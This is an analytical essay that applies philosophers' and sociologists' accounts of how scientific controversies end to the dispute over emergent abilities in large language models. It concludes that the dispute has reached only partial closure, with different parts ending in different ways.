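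Much of this work began with the Hastings Project, in which more than thirty scholars studied controversies in the United States between 1978 and 1982. It led to *Scientific Controversies* (1987), a collection edited by Engelhardt and Caplan, with chapters by the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and Ernan McMullin on how controversies end.

In *Ethical Theory and the Problem of Closure* (1987), Beauchamp defines closure as the termination of a controversy. He notes that the word ordinarily covers both disputes that end because someone has found the answer and those that end without one. He calls closure "an outcome, not a process", so whether a dispute has ended is a separate question from how it ended.

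According to Vallverdú's *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (2005), McMullin holds that a scientific controversy exists only if substantial parts of the scientific community see merit on both sides of a public disagreement. By this definition, a dispute can be over even if a few holdouts remain, but a cautious sentence in a textbook doesn't end it if the people doing the research still take both sides seriously.

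### Lists of endings

Vallverdú describes Beauchamp's five kinds of closure roughly as follows:

- sound argument: a decisive argument settles the matter;
- consensus: the people involved accept that the results are good enough to stop arguing, although no single argument is decisive;
- procedure: they follow rules that someone drew up beforehand for ending the controversy;
- natural death: most researchers move on to new problems and leave the old one unsolved;
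- negotiation: the parties make a deal that serves their interests.

Consensus, in which people come to accept certain results, is easy to confuse with negotiation, in which they agree on an ending to the dispute. Vallverdú calls a negotiated ending an arbitrary pact, even when experts make it.

McMullin's shorter list has three endings: resolution, when evidence and argument settle the controversy; closure, when something else settles it, such as a new law; and abandonment, when the people involved forget about it or die. Beauchamp uses "closure" for every kind of ending, which is the more useful sense here.

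The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker also wanted to explain how technologies settle into a standard form. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), they argued that groups can interpret the same fact or object differently until some "closure mechanism" ends the disagreement. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later discussion of their approach, describes two such mechanisms. In rhetorical closure, someone declares that no problem remains. In closure by redefinition, people replace an unsolved problem with one that no longer troubles them.

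*The Social Construction*, a set of course notes, uses the air-filled bicycle tyre as its example of redefinition. Dunlop saw the tyre as the best cure for vibration, but few people liked it, and sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration. The tyre also made bicycles faster, which won over important groups. It became standard because it solved the problem of speed, not because people had come to agree about vibration.

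In *Dichotomies and Types of Debate*, the philosopher Marcelo Dascal sorts debates into three types by how the parties argue. In a "discussion", the parties want the truth and share a method that can decide the matter, such as proof. In a "dispute", they want to win, have no shared method, and may need an outsider to end the fight. In a "controversy", which lies between these, they try to persuade each other and may question each other's methods, and the disagreement spreads beyond the original issue.

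Dascal associates controversies with "de-dichotomization", his term for showing that two opposed positions don't strictly contradict each other, which leaves room for others in between. At a neurology congress in 2007, two speakers had to say whether doctors should treat patients with a "clinically isolated syndrome", a first episode of symptoms that may turn out to be multiple sclerosis. One answered "Start early" and the other "Don't hurry". Both assumed that doctors should treat these patients at some point, so they disagreed only about when.

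The philosopher of biology John Beatty described another kind of disagreement, over "relative significance", in which both sides accept that an explanation is right for some cases but disagree about how many. Biologists, for example, have argued about how much molecular evolution comes from natural selection and how much from chance. Beatty's category is defined by what people disagree about, so it can apply to a dispute that has not ended.

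The table sets out what each ending would look like in the dispute over emergent abilities.

| Type of ending | What the record should show | What it does show |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument, or resolution | Opponents accept one side's case because of the evidence | They accept that scoring can create jumps, but not that it explains all of them |
| Consensus | Most people involved think the results are good enough to stop arguing | Cautious wording is common, but so are new experiments on the disputed points |
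| Procedure | The parties follow rules drawn up to decide the question | Nothing of the kind, though a conference award comes closest |
| Natural death, or abandonment | Researchers drop the question without an answer | True of some details about GPT-3, but not of sudden improvement in general |
| Negotiation | The parties deliberately agree on an ending | Both sides made concessions, but separately |
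| Closure by an outside authority | A law or official decision ends the dispute | No such decision |
| Rhetorical closure | People stop because someone has declared the problem solved | True of some popular accounts, but not of research |
| Redefinition | A new question replaces the old one and satisfies the people involved | New questions have partly replaced the old one, but remain unanswered |
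| De-dichotomization | The parties find that their claims are compatible | True of claims that name a metric |
| Relative significance | Both explanations are accepted, and people argue about their share | A good description of what remains |

### The case for negotiated closure by redefinition

"Negotiated closure" can also be used more loosely than Beauchamp uses it, to mean that the parties end up with a position neither held at the start. If they also replace the original question with one they can work on, the result is negotiated closure by redefinition. There is a good case that this happened here.

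In April 2023 the two sides looked irreconcilable. Wei and colleagues had described abilities that appear abruptly in larger models, and the Stanford preprint attributed existing claims of such abilities to how researchers had analyzed their results. Wei later conceded that scoring and noise might explain some of the jumps, and Schaeffer said that some abilities may really emerge. Of the eight summaries compared earlier, five leave the question open or say the answer depends on the metric, and none simply accepts the jumps as real.

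Dascal's account explains why this middle position was possible. "GPT-3 learned addition suddenly" and "GPT-3 learned addition gradually" seem to contradict, but both can be true once each names its metric. Dascal finds the same move in Plato's *Euthydemus*, where two sophists get Socrates to admit that he knows something, then conclude that he is "knowing" and so must know everything. Socrates escapes by adding that he is knowing only about that thing. Specifying "under exact match" in a claim about addition removes the false contradiction in the same way. Barak made a similar move when he combined the two positions in December 2023.

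The research questions have also changed. After the Stanford paper, Wei put more weight on whether anyone could forecast the jumps, and in 2024 Schaeffer worked on why forecasts fail. Krakauer and colleagues and Berti and colleagues turned to what happens inside the network. People who disagree about the original problem can still work on these questions together. For example, Van Adrichem and colleagues could forecast a model's score on GSM8K without deciding whether to call its rise emergent.

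### Nobody bargained

The dispute did not end by negotiation if negotiation means a deliberate deal, as it does in Beauchamp's list. Wei wrote a blog post, Schaeffer gave interviews, and other groups published experiments, but the two sides never met to exchange concessions and issued no joint statement.

In the looser sense, a settlement can be negotiated without a deal. In the 1830s, British geologists disagreed about how to classify some old rock formations. New evidence and mutual criticism repeatedly forced both sides to change their interpretations. Most of the leading geologists eventually accepted a new division of the Earth's history, the Devonian period, which neither side had foreseen. One can reasonably call this outcome negotiated, even though nobody brokered it, because each side's arguments limited what the other could keep defending.

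The dispute over emergent abilities only partly resembles the Devonian case. Wei's concessions do answer criticisms from the other side, but the Devonian period was a new idea, whereas both sides' original papers already contained much of the middle position. In 2022, Wei and colleagues treated scoring as at best a partial explanation, and the Stanford paper's limitations section left open that some abilities might really emerge. After 2023, the two sides mostly changed which of their statements they emphasised, dropping their main claims and keeping their qualifications.

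An account of emergent abilities that lists only the concessions would also make the dispute look like steady progress towards the present wording. Some statements went the other way, such as Rogers's unqualified claim in 2025 that the sharpness is an artifact. Pinch and Bijker complain of a similar problem in the history of technology. They cite a finding that only 9 articles in 25 volumes of the journal *Technology and Culture* dealt with failed innovations, which helps create the impression that development followed an orderly path to today's world.

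Redefinition describes the record better than negotiation does, but it hasn't fully closed the dispute. The bicycle tyre succeeded because it solved the new problem, which left its supporters nothing to argue about. But forecasting still has no general solution, and it isn't a wholly new problem, because the 2022 claim was partly about unpredictability. The search for mechanisms is a better example of replacement because it addresses a different question from the original one.

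Vallverdú thinks redefinition is useful only in limited and very specialised controversies. The argument over scaling curves may qualify, but the worry about dangerous abilities doesn't, because choosing another definition of "emergent" can't give testers more time to prepare.

### What the scoring argument settled

The Stanford side won only on the narrow point that a metric such as exact match can make smooth improvement look like a jump. The derivation establishes this, and Wei and Barak both accepted it. Later groups therefore checked their own jumps under continuous metrics.

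This is closure by sound argument in a strict sense. Vallverdú distinguishes arguments whose rules of evidence hold for everyone from those that depend on a community's history and culture. The step from a smooth loss to a steep exact-match score is mathematical, so it doesn't depend on what researchers value, though the choice between exact match and edit distance does.

McMullin's division of controversies by subject explains why Schaeffer and colleagues won only part of the dispute. He sorts them into controversies over facts, over theories, over principles, and those that mix scientific questions with politics or morality. Controversies over principles, which include the rules of method, are the hardest to resolve. Rescoring GPT-3's answers settled a fact about those outputs, but it couldn't settle whether partial credit measures an ability to add, which is a question of method. Berti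 and colleagues objected to edit distance, which gives partial credit, on this ground.

Opponents can also agree on an experiment's result but disagree about what it rules out. Dascal recounts how Robert Hooke accepted Isaac Newton's prism observations but denied that they ruled out every theory of light except Newton's. Similarly, someone can accept that LaMDA's jumps disappear under the Brier score and still doubt that the same would happen with every task on Wei's list. This doubt is reasonable because Du and colleagues reported a bend on MMLU that remains when the metric is changed.

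Some writers nevertheless treat the narrow win as a complete one. Vallverdú calls this "mimetic" closure, in which people adopt a decisive argument from elsewhere without checking it. His example is the sweetener cyclamate. After the US Food and Drug Administration banned it in 1969, the authorities in Sweden and Finland prepared within 72 hours to do the same, without running any tests of their own. A columnist who cites the Stanford paper as proof that sudden abilities are fictional does something similar. Readers who stop there consider the question closed, but the columnist has added no evidence to what the paper contained.

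### Whether people lost interest

If the dispute had died a natural death, researchers would have run fewer and fewer experiments on sudden improvement while the main questions stayed unanswered. The work described above shows no sign of this, since new experiments on random seeds, training data, attention patterns and forecasting appeared in 2025 and 2026.

A field that still has a handful of active groups could once have been much larger. Research on language models has also grown so much that a topic can attract more papers each year while its share of the research shrinks. A better measure of decline would be the number of studies each year that test whether some ability improves suddenly, divided by the number of studies of language-model abilities that year. Studies would be counted by what they test rather than by whether they contain the word "emergent", because some researchers have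 dropped the word and others use it for something else.

Interest has moved away from the original examples, since both sides now have better experiments to argue about. A researcher could still train a 40-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to see how well it adds, but the answer would be mainly of historical interest, because models with 7 billion parameters now add almost perfectly. This part of the dispute fits what McMullin calls "abandonment."

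### The NeurIPS award

Schaeffer and colleagues presented their paper as a talk at NeurIPS in December 2023, and the conference gave it one of two awards for outstanding papers in its main research track. This recognition and the earlier publicity from Stanford might have closed the dispute rhetorically, if researchers took the award as a sign that nothing was left to solve.

The order of events suggests that the prize did not end the dispute among specialists. Two months after the conference, Quanta Magazine was still quoting a researcher who thought that some jumps were real. Later in 2024, Du and colleagues published their loss threshold, and Snell and colleagues published a method for forecasting emergence. In September, even Schaeffer, who had received the award nine months earlier, said that the jury was still out.

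The award doesn't fit closure by procedure either. A procedure closes a controversy when people follow it to decide the question, as two laboratories might if they agreed beforehand on the models, metrics and cutoffs for a joint test. An awards committee judges whether a paper is outstanding, and an outstanding paper can be wrong or only partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues also claimed less than their paper is known for. They wrote in the abstract that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models", which leaves open the possibility that they are.

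The prize may still have affected what people outside the field believe. Someone with no time to read the experiments can reasonably give weight to a major conference's opinion, and the word "mirage" is easy to remember. But the committee may have chosen the paper because its argument had already persuaded many researchers, in which case the argument would have caused both the award and the change of opinion. One could test this by comparing how writers described emergent abilities just before and just after December 2023. If the award itself mattered, confident statements that emergence is an artifact should have become more common then, especially among writers who cite no other evidence.

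The 2022 paper is also widely cited, so a reader could not clearly tell from fame alone which side had won.

### Whether the dispute has closed at all

McMullin counts a dispute as ongoing if substantial parts of the community see merit on both sides. Whether this dispute qualifies depends on how the sides are defined. Few researchers who study the question now seem to argue that every reported jump is real or that every one is an artifact of scoring. But Sun and Wang found gradual change across thousands of models, while Du and colleagues and Gu and colleagues found thresholds in models they had trained themselves. A fair-minded reader can see merit in all three, and Berti and colleagues say the debate continues.

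This remaining disagreement is about what Beatty called relative significance, which here means how many of the jumps each explanation accounts for. The metric explains some jumps, and luck, data mixtures or changes inside the network may explain others. Saying "it depends on the metric" doesn't settle the disagreement, because that would be equally true if the metric explained 5% of the reported jumps or 95%.

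Researchers would also have to agree on how to count the jumps. Excluding prompting and training techniques, Wei's list of 137 has 125 entries: 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects and 7 tasks from other papers. Suppose the jumps on MMLU are real and all the others come from scoring. Counted by entry, 51 of the 125 jumps are real, or 41%. But the 51 subjects belong to one exam, and if MMLU counts once, only 1 of 75 jumps is real, or about 1%. Two sides that agree about every task could therefore still disagree about whether scoring explains nearly all the cases or leaves two-fifths of them unexplained.

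Disputes over the relative significance of several explanations can last a long time without anyone making a mistake. They tend to become less heated once people see that several of the explanations are correct, because nobody has to win. That may be why the dispute over emergent abilities looks more settled than it is. Its tone has changed more than the evidence on its main remaining question.

### Different endings for different parts

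Vallverdú argues that scientific controversies rarely occur alone. He prefers the term "controversy fields" for groups of related disagreements among different people, which can end in different ways and at different times. Cyclamate disappeared from the American market after 1969 but remained on sale in Spain, so it would have been unhelpful to ask simply whether the controversy over its safety had ended.

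The parts of this dispute ended in different ways, so labeling each part works better than using a single label. Sound argument settled whether scoring can create a jump. Researchers abandoned the question of how GPT-3's addition score changed between its two largest sizes. The apparent conflict between "sudden" and "gradual" mostly disappeared once people named the metric, because both descriptions could then be true. This is de-dichotomization. Some general readers took their conclusion from headlines, which is a rhetorical or mimetic ending.

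Three parts of the dispute remain open. Researchers don't know what share of the reported jumps comes from scoring, can't yet say in general when a forecast from small models will work, and haven't agreed on what "emergent" should mean. They may never agree on a definition, and perhaps don't need to, as long as writers say which one they are using.

"Negotiated closure by redefinition" is therefore a fair description of how the two camps stopped talking past each other, if "negotiated" means only that both sides adjusted. It is misleading as a description of the whole dispute, because it suggests that the parties created a new position and that the new questions ended the old one. Neither is quite true, so "partial closure" is more accurate.

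### Findings that would reopen it

Some of the settled parts could become controversial again. The mathematics of the scoring argument will hold, but new evidence could make the argument less important. Researchers might train models at many closely spaced sizes, with dozens of seeds at each, and find that the average loss on a task drops sharply at the same size every time. Scoring, luck and gaps between model sizes could not easily explain this. A few such results on ordinary language tasks would revive the original claim that some abilities appear suddenly as models get larger.

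Results in the other direction could turn partial closure into a win for the Stanford side. Researchers could test several recent model families on most of the tasks on Wei's list, using suitable continuous metrics, and publish the curves. If nearly every jump disappeared, including those on MMLU, the few that remained would look like isolated oddities. To be convincing, the researchers would need to choose the metrics before seeing the scores and show that each one tracks the ability in question.

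The best evidence on whether sudden rises in ability are unpredictable would be forecasts that researchers publish before anyone trains the larger model. A single miss would show only that one method had failed. If several methods with good records all missed the same ability by a wide margin, that would greatly strengthen Wei's view that some rises can't be forecast. A long run of accurate forecasts, including some for abilities that small models never show, would weaken it.

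A dispute can also reopen because of events elsewhere. Saccharin won commercial acceptance after the Second World War, although criticism continued. In 1977 its safety came into serious question again in the United States, partly, according to Vallverdú, because of the earlier fight over cyclamate, another sweetener. If a new AI model surprised its testers with a dangerous ability, people would probably start arguing about emergence again, even if the surprise had nothing to do with the curves from 2022.
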